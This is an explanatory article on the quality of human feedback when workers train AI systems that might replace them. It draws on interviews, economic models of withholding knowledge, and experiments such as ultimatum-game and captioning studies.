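# Human feedback quality when workers train the AI systems that may replace them

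## What does it mean to train your own replacement?

Many AI systems learn a job from people who already do it. These people label examples, write model answers, correct or rate the system's attempts, or do their usual work while software records them. Anything they provide in these ways that a developer uses to train or steer an AI system is called human feedback. Some of these workers expect the finished system to take over their work, which gives them a reason to provide bad feedback. How often they do so is a fairly new research question, and few studies measure it directly.

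*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes Katya, a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing and found that AI had already automated much of the work. She then took a job with Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. She and hundreds of others wrote requests that a user might make to a chatbot, the ideal reply to each, and a detailed checklist of what made that reply ideal. Each task took several hours. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training. The idea of the job depressed her, but she enjoyed the work and the pay was very good.

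### Contractors, employees and raters

Katya's old job was gone before she started, as were those of many contractors who teach a system their former trade. Dzieza also interviewed an illustrator who had lost 85 percent of her work in a year, and an online tutor whose employer had replaced him with a chatbot and who now marks where speech starts and ends in audio clips. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features Bettina Blass, a German freelance journalist who got fewer writing assignments and then spent a year and a half writing the rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles. Bad data would not give any of these people their old jobs back, but they can still lose the training work, which, as Dzieza writes in a passage that Longreads excerpted, lasts only until the machine can imitate the skill.

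Employees have more to lose, because they still hold the job. Often the employer doesn't ask them to teach anything and just records them working, as Meta does with its employees' screens and keystrokes. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of an AI assistant rolled out among more than 5,000 customer-support workers. The developers had trained the assistant on the conversations of successful workers, and it spread those workers' habits to everyone else. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices. A skilled worker can keep the job in such a rollout but still lose the advantage of having a scarce skill.

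Some employees deliberately teach a system without knowing that it threatens their jobs. Kathryn Sullivan worked at Commonwealth Bank in Australia for 25 years, the last few on a team that wrote scripts and procedures for the bank's new messaging system. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she recalls being excited about the chatbot and not thinking about AI until it took her job. Hers was one of 45 roles that the bank cut, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*. The bank offered the staff a chance to stay after their union brought a case. Sullivan had no motive to hold anything back while she wrote the scripts. Workers' incentive to train a system badly depends on whether they expect it to replace them at the time, so a count of people who lost their jobs to systems they trained will overstate how many had that incentive.

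A developer can use raters' grades of an AI system's output to train an automatic rater. Workers who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic feared this use of their grades, according to Business Standard's summary of a WIRED investigation. Not every rating trains a model, however. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Google described the ratings as one measure of how well its systems work and denied that they directly affect its models. On that account, a bad rating would mislead the people who run the system without changing the system itself.

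### How feedback enters a system

An annotator here is anyone a company pays to label, rate, correct or write training data. A label is a category or mark attached to an item, such as "blurred" for a video or a timestamp for a pause in speech. During training, the model predicts the label, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the annotator's label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to shrink the gap.

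A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, such as Katya's ideal replies. Some of the workers Dzieza interviewed also write out every step that led to the reply, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The developer then adjusts the model to make the demonstrated words more probable in response to similar requests. The model imitates what the worker wrote, so anything the worker knew but left out has no effect on it.

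A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two outputs is better. Developers commonly use these labels to train a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a human rater. In the standard version, the reward model gives each output a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator prefers A. The developer trains the reward model to give scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, then trains the main system to produce outputs that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the annotators' choices.

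The checklists that Katya wrote, which the industry calls rubrics, do a similar job. A program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for advertising copy or a legal brief, so AI companies pay professionals to spell out what good work looks like. A grader can then apply one rubric to many outputs, and if a criterion is wrong, the grader will misgrade all of them.

Work records are the logs, edits and screen recordings that a job leaves behind. A system can look them up while it runs, without being trained on them. Developers can also turn them into the other forms of feedback. For example, a transcript of a successful call can serve as a demonstration, and a worker's decision to accept or reject a draft is close to a preference label. A worker can do little to spoil this kind of feedback without also doing the job worse. Ekelhart and colleagues make the related point that workers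 who want to keep their knowledge out of an assistant may have to give up the tool through which their employer organizes the work.

### One correction, from log to successor

Ekelhart and colleagues use the term expertise capture for the process by which an organization's AI resources absorb a worker's judgment. Their definition has three conditions: a worker contributes some judgment, the contribution persists in a usable form, and the organization still controls the result after the worker stops taking part. They illustrate it with a hypothetical customer-support case that follows a single correction from start to finish.

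An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer. The support worker replaces it with one granting an approved hardship exception. The system stores the draft, the revised reply and the worker's identity in an interaction log. At this point, anyone with access can find and delete the correction if the organization has kept track of the copies.

A quality team then reviews the exchange and approves it as an example for future use. Software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the assistant can retrieve it when a customer sends a similar message. The draft and the revision also become a preference pair, with the revision marked as the better answer. Tracing the worker's contribution depends on a record that links each of these items to the log. If software has summarized several cases together, it may no longer be possible to separate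 one person's judgment from the client details and other people's contributions.

Next, the developer tunes the assistant on many such pairs, using a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction. The tuned assistant runs on W + BA, where A and B are two narrow matrices learned in training. Every pair changes the same entries of A and B, and each change depends on the earlier ones, so the hardship case has no separate set of numbers that anyone could remove. The organization can delete the whole adapter or retrain without the pair, but retraining is expensive and requires a clean copy of the remaining data. Methods that try to make a model unlearn one item are approximate, can damage other abilities and are hard to verify.

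Finally, the company builds a successor assistant that incorporates the adapter, or trains a new model on the old one's outputs. A model trained on those outputs can reproduce the worker's judgment without having processed the original exchange, so deleting that exchange may have no effect on the model. Ordinary data rules don't cover most of this. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes its logs after ninety days but tunes a model on them in the second week.

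They are mainly concerned with what a departing worker can take along or withdraw. The same trail also helps with finding bad feedback. If a worker's correction was wrong, a reviewer can fix it in the log within minutes. Once an adapter has been trained on it, an engineer who notices the assistant misbehaving has to trace the problem back to one entry among many, and may find that nobody kept the links needed to do so.

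### Five ways for feedback to go wrong

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply refusing to waive a fee for a customer who qualifies for a hardship exception, and a support agent has to approve or correct the draft.

- Honest error: the agent misremembers the income limit, believes that the refusal is right and approves it.
- Shirking is giving less effort than the employer paid for, with no aim of harming the system. The agent approves the refusal without reading it.
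- Withholding means leaving out knowledge one has, so that the system never sees it. The agent writes a correct exception but leaves out the question she always asks to find out who qualifies.
- Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. The agent could write a clear exception in a minute and submits a muddled one, so that hardship cases look too difficult to hand to a machine.
- Poisoning is deliberately supplying wrong data in order to change what the system learns. The agent knows that the customer qualifies and approves the refusal anyway, and does the same with every similar case, so that the tuned assistant will turn such customers away.

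Honest error, shirking and poisoning all leave the same log entry, one approved refusal. They differ in the agent's reason, which the log does not record. Withholding is even harder to spot because the logged answer is correct. The kind of evidence a study offers therefore matters. Researchers can ask workers what they intend, but a stated intention to hold back does not establish that anyone did. They can also observe what workers do or measure how accurate the data is, though a high error rate alone does not reveal a motive.

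### What the employer cannot see

Economists treat training your own replacement as a principal-agent problem. The employer (the principal) delegates a task to a worker (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the employer doesn't.

The employer cannot fully see the worker's effort, a problem economists call hidden action. Mercor had its contractors install software that tracked their activity to the second. After the target time dropped from eight hours to three and a half, one retail expert in Dzieza's feature switched the software off and asked chatbots to help write her tasks, which the rules forbade. A television writer switched it off so that he could read the instructions unpaid and appear faster. In both cases, the employer misjudged the effort. Companies therefore rely on what they can count. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), an editor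 who wrote ideal answers for a data company recalls that a supervisor praised the quality of the work but warned that the speed was a problem.

The employer also cannot see what the worker knows. This problem of hidden information is severe here because the employer is trying to buy the knowledge it lacks. Mid-career professionals at Mercor complained to Dzieza about managers in their twenties who barely understood the fields they were trying to automate. Such a manager can check that a lawyer's rubric has twenty criteria, but probably won't notice that the most important one is missing.

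Neither difficulty is special to AI, and any employer who buys data work faces both. Usually, though, the worker is indifferent to what happens to the data afterwards. Someone who draws boxes around traffic lights earns the same whether or not the buyer's car ever drives itself. The worker's payoff is roughly pay minus the cost of effort, and the employer's main worry is shirking. When the system may replace the worker, the payoff gains another term:

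payoff = pay − cost of effort − (added chance of replacement × rent).

Rent is how much more the job is worth to the worker than their next best alternative. The added chance of replacement is close to zero for one contractor among the roughly 5,000 who tagged Instagram videos on a single Mercor project, but it could be large for the only agent who understands the hardship rules. Where the last term is large, the worker may prefer to give worse data even if good data takes no more effort, and checking that people are busy doesn't prevent this.

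The economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry built a model of this conflict in October 2026. According to *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026), the employer in their model cannot train the system without the worker's cooperation, and successful training ends the worker's job. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how many workers resist.

Financial need has the opposite effect. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews about outsourced data work in Venezuela and Argentina. It found that poverty and dependence on the work left people little choice but to follow instructions without questioning them. The research questions were about how instructions shape data, not fear of replacement, but workers who have that fear also face the pressure the study describes. After Mercor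 cancelled Katya's first project within days, it offered her another on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes to sign the contract and join a call. She accepted and worked until she could not stay awake.

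## When does a worker gain by holding back?

Workers had reasons to hide what they could do long before AI. Suppose a factory pays $1 a piece and workers normally make 100 pieces a day. One worker finds a way to make 150. If she uses it openly, she earns $150 a day until the manager cuts the rate to 67 cents, and she then has to make 150 pieces to earn the old $100. If she hides the method, she can make her usual 100 pieces with less effort for as long as nobody notices. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Employers respond to high output by raising targets or cutting pay, so workers who expect this produce less than they could.

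Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, formally modelled the problem, prompted by failed attempts to introduce piece rates around 1900. In his model, the firm has less information than the worker and can't see how hard she tries. If neither side can commit to its future behaviour, no pay scheme will stop her from restricting output. Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, studied new techniques, like the trick in the example. They show that in a competitive environment firms will inevitably cut the rate and workers will keep their good ideas to themselves, though piece rates can win workers' cooperation in some less competitive settings.

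Competition for workers can weaken the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in experiments, but these nearly vanished when they introduced labour-market competition. Macleod and Kenemoto, in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, reach a similar result in theory for workers who hide their ability. If other employers compete for experienced workers, a fast worker whose firm cuts her rate can move to one that will pay for her speed. They contrast this with Gibbons's case, in which the firm doesn't know how difficult the job is. There, a worker who reveals that the job is easy gives the firm information that no rival will pay her for.

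Training an AI system is probably closer to revealing a method than to demonstrating speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI makes tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) "alienable", meaning that it can be separated from the person who has it. Once software has learned a worker's method, rival employers have less reason to outbid each other for her, and outside offers protect her less.

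### A model of withholding

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this conflict for AI over two periods. In the first, the company and each worker agree on a wage, and the worker then decides how much knowledge to put into the job. Her skill, θ, is the most she can contribute, and k is what she actually contributes. Concealing the rest takes effort because she has to keep work off the record. The model represents this effort as a cost, c(k), which is zero if she conceals nothing.

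The company then trains an AI system on what everyone contributed. The quality of the system is α, measured as the output it would produce in the worker's place, either alone or in the hands of an unskilled worker. In the second period the two sides bargain again. Without the AI, losing the worker would cost the company her whole output, θ. Now it would lose only θ − α. The worker gets a share γ of that difference, where γ is her bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, so her later wage is γ·max(θ − α, 0). When she chooses k, the first wage is already settled, and she picks the level that gives her the most in total:

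first wage − c(k) + ψ · γ · max(θ − α(k), 0).

The symbol ψ is the weight she puts on the future. If no AI is possible, the last term doesn't depend on k, so she has no reason to hide anything. If the AI is possible but she doesn't know about it, she also contributes everything and finds out later that her wage has fallen. Kathryn Sullivan was in roughly that position when she wrote scripts for her bank's messaging system.

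A skilled worker can gain by holding back because the company can't pay her for full disclosure. It doesn't know what she knows until it has recorded her, so it can't check whether her contribution is complete and refuse to pay if it isn't. It also can't promise in the first period what it will pay in the second. If her later wage were guaranteed, she would have nothing to protect.

Cullen and colleagues' examples of concealment include sandbagging, evading surveillance, degrading documentation and contaminating data. These differ in practice, but the model treats each as a reduction in k. A worker who contaminates the data could make the system worse than if she had contributed nothing, which the model doesn't allow for. It also can't represent obstruction, where someone keeps doing the job while preventing the system from learning it, because in the model anything she hides from the AI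 is also missing from her current output.

### Why colleagues matter

How much a worker can protect by holding back depends on what her colleagues do. Cullen and colleagues assume that workers' contributions are substitutes, meaning that what the system gains from one more person falls, or at least does not rise, as it learns more from the others. Their assumption allows for a system that copies the best worker, so that α depends only on the largest contribution. This fits customer service reasonably well, since they write that AI firms there often ask for recordings of a company's top performers.

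In this example, two support agents each have skill θ = 10 and bargaining power γ = 0.5, and care equally about both periods (ψ = 1). The AI reaches 80% of the best contribution. Each agent can conceal up to 4 units of knowledge, at a cost of 0.2 per unit.

If both agents share everything, α is 8 and each earns a later wage of 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1. If both conceal 4 units, the best contribution is 6, α is 4.8 and the later wage is 2.6. Subtracting the 0.8 cost of concealment leaves each agent with 1.8. But if only one conceals, the system learns from the other and α is still 8. The agent who concealed then earns the same wage of 1 and keeps only 0.2 after the cost of concealment.

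Each agent therefore does best by matching the other. Whether both share, both conceal, or both contribute the same amount in between, neither gains by changing alone. Contributing less than a colleague takes more effort without making the system worse, while contributing one unit more saves 0.2 in effort but reduces later wages by 0.4.

The agents can't see each other's choices. With these numbers, concealing is the better choice for an agent only if she thinks her colleague is more likely than not to conceal too. In a larger team, she would need to be much more confident that each colleague will conceal, because one who shares is enough to train the system. With ten colleagues who decide independently, she would have to believe that each conceals with a probability above 93%. Workers in a large team would therefore need to coordinate to protect their wages, while a sole expert can protect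 hers alone. Gans and Landry's model is closest to the sole expert's case, because the employer in it can't train the system without the worker's cooperation.

The formula also suggests that some workers have little to gain by concealing what they know. Each unit that a sole expert conceals preserves 0.8γ of later wages and costs 0.2, so concealing leaves the expert worse off when γ is below 0.25. An annotator with almost no bargaining power may therefore cooperate. A worker whom the system will outperform anyway also has little to gain. If a worker with skill 10 shares everything, a colleague with skill 7 faces a system of quality 8 and earns nothing later, whether she conceals or not. Many contractors who train AI in a trade they have already lost are in a similar position, though they may still want the training work to last.

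These results depend on contributions being substitutes. Suppose instead that one agent knows who qualifies for a hardship exception, another knows how to enter it in the billing software, and the assistant is useless without both. Each agent's knowledge is then more valuable to the company when the other shares, which makes the option of holding it back more valuable to the agent. Real jobs probably involve both kinds of knowledge. A company can learn how to calm an angry customer from almost anyone who is good at it, but only one person may remember why a particular client has a special discount.

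### What concealment costs both sides

So far the first wage has been fixed. But a company that expects its workers to conceal will offer a lower first wage, because they will produce less. Applying the model's bargaining rule to the two agents gives the following totals over both periods.

| Outcome | First wage | Cost of concealing | Later wage | Worker's total | Company's total per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
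| No AI | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Both conceal | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10 |

If both agents conceal, they end up with less than if both had shared, because the first wage falls by as much as the later wage rises and they also bear the cost of concealing. Concealing is still rational for each of them at that point, since the wage has already dropped and the colleague is concealing. The company is no better off than if the technology didn't exist.

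The outcome can also be worse for the company. Cullen and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which workers can freely conceal everything, every contribution improves the AI, and the AI never outperforms a worker. Each worker gains by contributing less, whatever the others do, so they all contribute nothing. The company gets no output in the first period and no AI in the second, and the workers lose their first wage. Everyone would be better off if the company could credibly promise not to train on the workers' output. Cullen and colleagues also compare rules that give workers ownership of the data.

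Nobody can keep a job while contributing nothing, so the extreme case is a limit rather than a forecast. In most workplaces, workers also lose a lot by concealing what they know, especially if they have to give up an AI assistant to do it, a problem Ekelhart and colleagues raise. If they would lose enough, workers share everything even though they know it will lower their pay.

### When training the AI pays

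In Cullen and colleagues' model, a better AI always weakens the worker's position. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, reach a different result because in their model the manager can't see how much effort the worker makes. The worker can train an "AI twin", a system that imitates her way of working. Training itself is no burden to her, so she would decline only for strategic reasons.

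After the training, the worker either makes an effort, at a cost c, or leaves the job to the AI. The probability of a good result is π0 if the AI works alone and π1 if the worker and the AI work together, with π1 always higher. The manager sees only the result, and therefore pays a bonus t for a good one and nothing for a bad one. Effort is worth the worker's while if π1·t − c is at least π0·t, so the smallest bonus that will do is t = c/(π1 − π0). She receives it with probability π1. Subtracting her effort cost leaves a surplus of

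c·π0/(π1 − π0).

The worker earns this surplus because she could rely on the AI without making an effort and still collect the bonus with probability π0, so the manager has to pay her enough to make the effort worthwhile. The surplus grows as π0 rises toward π1, because a good result is then weaker evidence that she made an effort. Some invented numbers show how this affects her decision to train the system.

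| Situation | c | π0 | π1 | Bonus | Worker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Training mainly helps worker and AI together | 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Training mainly helps the AI alone | 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 4.0 | 2.40 |
| As in the row above, and effort gets easier | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 0.96 |

In the second row, training raises the success rate to 95% but leaves the worker worse off, because her effort now makes a more visible difference and a smaller bonus is enough to motivate her. In the third row, she gains by making the AI nearly as good as herself. In the last row, she loses that gain because the AI also makes her work much easier, so the manager can get the same effort for less money. Workers, at least those who think this far ahead, could therefore resist a system that takes over the tedious part of their job more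 than one that doesn't.

The manager stops hiring the worker when her expected pay exceeds the value she adds. In the third row, she raises the chance of a good result by 0.25, and her expected pay is 0.85 × 4 = 3.4. If a good result is worth 40 more to the company than a bad one, she adds 0.25 × 40 = 10 and keeps her job. If it is worth only 8 more, she adds 2, and the manager uses the AI without her. Before training, when a good result was also worth 8 more, she added 3.2 for an expected pay of 2 and was worth hiring. A worker who foresees this will stop training the system before it reaches that point. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that displacement is more likely where quality matters less, such as for a meme on a blog rather than a painting at auction.

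The training also has to benefit the company. If a good result is worth 20 more than a bad one, the company would keep the worker after the training in the third row, but it would earn 13.6 instead of 14 because her bonus has risen faster than her results. It would have no reason to provide a trainable system. In this example, both sides gain only if the difference is at least 28, so the range in which the worker is willing to train the AI and the company is willing to pay for it may be narrow.

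Wu and Sundararajan link these quantities to two properties of a task. Editability is how easily a person can change the AI's output to reach the desired quality. In the model, training reduces effort costs faster when the output is easy to edit. Verifiability is whether the manager can judge the AI's output without the worker's help. If the manager can, the AI alone becomes useful faster, and π0 rises towards π1. Workers therefore have the strongest reasons to train a system when its output is easy to verify and hard to edit. Wu and Sundararajan give software maintenance and art as examples. They class customer service as easy to verify and easy to edit, financial modelling as hard to verify and easy to edit, and mathematical proofs as hard to verify and hard to edit.

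It is not clear how well this classification predicts behaviour. They drew it from studies of how AI affects productivity, not from workers' decisions about whether to train AI. They also suggest that a banking analyst is more likely to improve a financial-modelling system if the bank still needs her to vouch for the model. This seems to contradict the classification, because needing her to vouch for the model would make the task hard to verify, and their theory predicts the least training for such tasks. The worker's gain from holding back also disappears if the manager can observe effort directly, since the manager can then pay for it. Tracking software like Mercor's is an attempt to observe effort, though some contractors got around it.

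In a two-period version of the model, the manager sets the bonus first and the worker then decides how much to train the system. A worker who considers only the current period trains it as much as she can, because that makes success more likely and her work easier. In the next period, the manager may no longer need her. She is most likely to lose her job this way on the tasks where training brings the largest immediate benefit.

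A worker replaced by the AI she trained might get her job back. Wu and Sundararajan consider an AI whose performance declines without fresh training, for instance because products and customers change. The employer eventually rehires the worker to retrain it, uses the improved system for a while, and repeats the cycle. A worker who foresees this can expect the system's decline to protect some of her future income even if she withholds nothing.

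### Motives outside the models

Real workers, unlike these, have motives besides money and effort, and some of those motives make them more willing to share. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 full-time professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources completed a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount or rating an employee's performance. Software extracted reusable knowledge from their answers, and the participants then decided whether to release it to an organization's repository. The researchers randomly assigned whether human professionals or AI systems would use the material.

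Of the 31 people in the human group, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 in the AI group. These were observed decisions, and a second decision about a real repository gave broadly similar results. But the participants didn't work for the organization in the scenario, so refusing protected no actual job, and their reasons are more informative than the exact percentages. Sixteen people in the human group mentioned benefits to others, compared with eight in the AI group. One person in the human group saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics". Five people in the AI group worried about replacement, compared with one in the human group. Neither model includes the benefit of helping a colleague, and some people seem to value helping less when the recipient is a machine.

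Pride in one's work also discourages holding back. A support agent who submits a muddled answer to mislead the system has also written a bad answer, possibly to a customer who needed a good one. An agent who minds that has a reason to avoid concealment beyond the effort it takes.

Concerns about fairness can lead workers to hold back even when they gain nothing by it. In Song and colleagues' study, the AI group expected credit for their contributions to raise their willingness to share more than the human group did (6.1 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change). Credit alone changes neither the quality of the AI nor the wage in either model. Refusals to sell data are also hard to explain by self-interest. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a later experiment by Cullen, Li and Li with 971 survey workers. Of those who learned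 about AI training, 41% turned down $10 for their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. One person's old answers would hardly affect a system trained on many people's, so a worker who cared only about money should have taken the $10.

Neither model includes a risk of getting caught. In the example with two agents, each gains 0.8 by concealing if the other conceals too, so an expected penalty above 0.8 would deter them. For example, a 10% chance of losing something worth 10 would be enough. Withholding is harder to spot than a false label, so workers who are afraid of getting caught would tend to prefer withholding to poisoning.

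Finally, workers in these models know how much their data will improve the system. A real support agent doesn't know what her colleagues have already taught the system, or whether the company could buy a similar one elsewhere. If she thinks her records make no difference, she has no financial reason to conceal anything, even if she is sure the system will take her job.

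## Do people teach differently when they know an AI is learning?

Cullen and colleagues tested these models in early 2025 by telling some workers that records of their work can train an AI, then comparing their responses with those of workers who weren't told. The participants were 1,039 full-time workers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Everyone watched a two-minute video about AI at work. Both versions showed AI handling customer calls, expense reports and slide decks, and warned that it might be able to do some of the viewer's tasks. Only one version explained that such systems learn from recordings of people at work. The researchers randomly chose who saw that version, so any difference between the groups comes from learning about training data and not from a general fear of AI.

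At the start, only 17% of participants recognized in both scenarios they were given that examples from expert workers were the most useful training data. Those who then watched a video explanation answered an average of 1.5 of three similar questions correctly, compared with 1.0 in the control group. Because the explanation was only partly effective, a full understanding might have a larger effect than the one the researchers measured.

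The researchers then asked participants whether they would refuse each of five requests from their employer, such as documenting their work or recording a demonstration of it, and averaged the answers into a withholding index. A "sandbagging" index covered three intended reactions to being monitored: working more slowly, doing worse work and avoiding the monitored channels. Finally, the researchers made a real request. They asked participants, who all earned money from surveys, for permission to use their answers to build an AI that could take surveys in people's place.

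Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Type of evidence | Effect of the explanation | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding index | Stated intention | 35% higher | One of the five questions has p = 0.03, three have p between 0.06 and 0.09, and one has p = 0.24 |
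| Sandbagging index | Stated intention | 19% higher | Not significant |
| Releasing today's survey answers for AI training | Actual decision | 3% lower | Marginal |
| Price for a 100-minute survey to train the AI | Asking price | $13 (25%) higher | Not significant |
| The same, after a reminder that others might charge less | Asking price | $4 (10%) higher | Described only as suggestive |

Within the sandbagging index, workers who saw the explanation were somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but almost the same share of both groups said they would do worse work (p = 0.88). These workers seem to have thought more about withholding their knowledge than about recording bad work. They were also fairly privileged. Nearly three quarters managed someone, and those on a salary earned $86,502 on average, so their answers may be a poor guide to what a freelance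 annotator would do.

### Stated intentions and real decisions

The 35% and the 3% are not directly comparable because they have different bases. The withholding index counts refusals, which were uncommon, while the 3% is a fall in the number of people who agreed to release their answers, as nearly everyone did. If, for example, 93% of the control group released their answers, a 3% fall would bring this down to about 90%, and refusals would rise from 7% to about 10%, an increase of around 40%. The effect on real decisions may therefore have been about as large as the effect on intentions, so the figures don't show that workers talk about holding back but rarely do it. Both effects were small in absolute terms, and the evidence for both is fairly weak.

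The asking prices are also hard to interpret. The $13 and $4 differences imply that the control group asked for around $50 without the reminder about competition and around $35 to $40 with it. If so, the reminder lowered prices by about as much as the explanation raised them. That fits the theory that workers have little to gain by holding out for a higher price when colleagues can supply the same knowledge.

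The team's later experiment, with the $10 offer for past survey answers, gives much stronger evidence. With nearly 500 people in each group, random variation would typically produce a gap of about three percentage points between the refusal rates, but the actual gap was 16 points. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that participants who saw the explanation were also significantly less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage.

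The later video may have had a larger effect because it told participants that their own survey answers could train AI, whereas the 2025 video was about recordings made at work. But the control groups also behaved differently. In the first experiment, nearly everyone gave their answers away, while in the second, a quarter of the control group turned down $10 for theirs. Perhaps the offer of money made people wonder what the data was worth, or what the buyer wanted it for. The overall refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how workers would respond to a request from their employer.

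None of these decisions could make the data worse. The survey answers already existed when the researchers asked for them, so participants could only hand them over or refuse. The professionals who decided whether to release their sales or management know-how to AI systems were in the same position. A developer can see a refusal and look for another source, but it can't easily tell when a worker who agreed to help has left out the best part.

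### Teaching an AI to be fair

Other experiments have measured the input people give a system when they know it is learning. The best-known series uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they would earn more by accepting any offer above zero.

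Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play 24 rounds as the player who accepts or rejects, with $10 to split in each round. They told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did (p = 0.01), while the two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals differ from one another.)

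These participants could have been rejecting unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment with 335 people therefore added a group whose AI would face only other players. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than the control group did, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Some also turned down offers of $4, which the control group usually accepted.

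Rejecting an offer cost players very little. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid the player 5% of what they had earned in it, so turning down $3 meant giving up 15 cents, and only if that round was the one picked. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake, since other experiments have found that players accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger.

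It isn't clear that the participants were trying to teach the AI anything. TRIADS, the research institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, describes another version of the experiment in which nobody would ever play against the trained AI. The results were very similar, even though participants had nobody to protect from unfair offers. A simpler explanation is possible, because participants who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not. People who feel watched may follow social norms more closely, whether or not the watcher is learning from them.

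*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five studies and again found that people changed their behaviour when they were training an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), players kept holding out for fair offers after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything. If they had rejected offers only to influence the AI, they should have stopped then. Kool, one of the researchers, saw this as a sign of habit, though the team had not asked participants about their motives. The result also means that a developer can't restore people's normal behaviour just by announcing that training has ended.

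*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports the most relevant test for workers with something to lose. The AI was learning how to respond to proposals that the participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants who expected to make those proposals had a reason to accept low offers, both to take the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and mostly passed up the chance to profit by skewing the training data.

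Participants gave up money to provide this feedback, and it pushed the system towards fairness, so these results don't show people sabotaging an AI. Still, the feedback would mislead a developer who wanted to predict which offers people normally accept, even though no one had been lazy or malicious. People's idea of how an AI should behave can affect what they teach it, and that idea isn't always benign. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

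### When AI judges or supplies the work

Workers may also take less care because their audience is a machine. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested this with image captioning, a common annotation task. They asked 208 people on Prolific to describe 20 everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges, and paid a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. About half of the participants knew that ChatGPT would rank the captions, while the rest knew that a graduate student would.

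People with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). Among captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader. All these differences were significant at the 5% level. Each caption competed only with others that had the same judge, so participants couldn't have been relying on ChatGPT to mark more generously.

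Participants were also more likely to use outside tools when an AI judged them. The rate, estimated mainly from how often they pasted text, rose from about 10% to 20%. Yet captions written with outside help tended to be better, so copying from a chatbot doesn't explain the drop in quality.

The experiment measured data quality, so it is more informative than a survey of intentions. But the choice of judge changed the length of the captions as well as their quality, so a comparison at equal length doesn't establish that the average caption was worse, only that the extra words added less than they normally would. The AI also graded people rather than learning from them, and nobody's job was at risk. If the effect carries over to training data, it would be a mild form of shirking, and companies might accept it, since grading every caption cost Almog and colleagues $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with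 three graduate students.

Disliking AI doesn't necessarily make people worse at training it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. They showed a weak tendency to save effort by leaving the AI's mistakes in place. But the annotators who liked AI least were more accurate overall, mainly because they let fewer mistakes through. This is a correlation, and people who dislike AI may differ from the others in experience or patience. Still, it suggests that suspicion of AI can help annotators find its errors. An employer who screened out people with negative views of AI could end up with worse labels.

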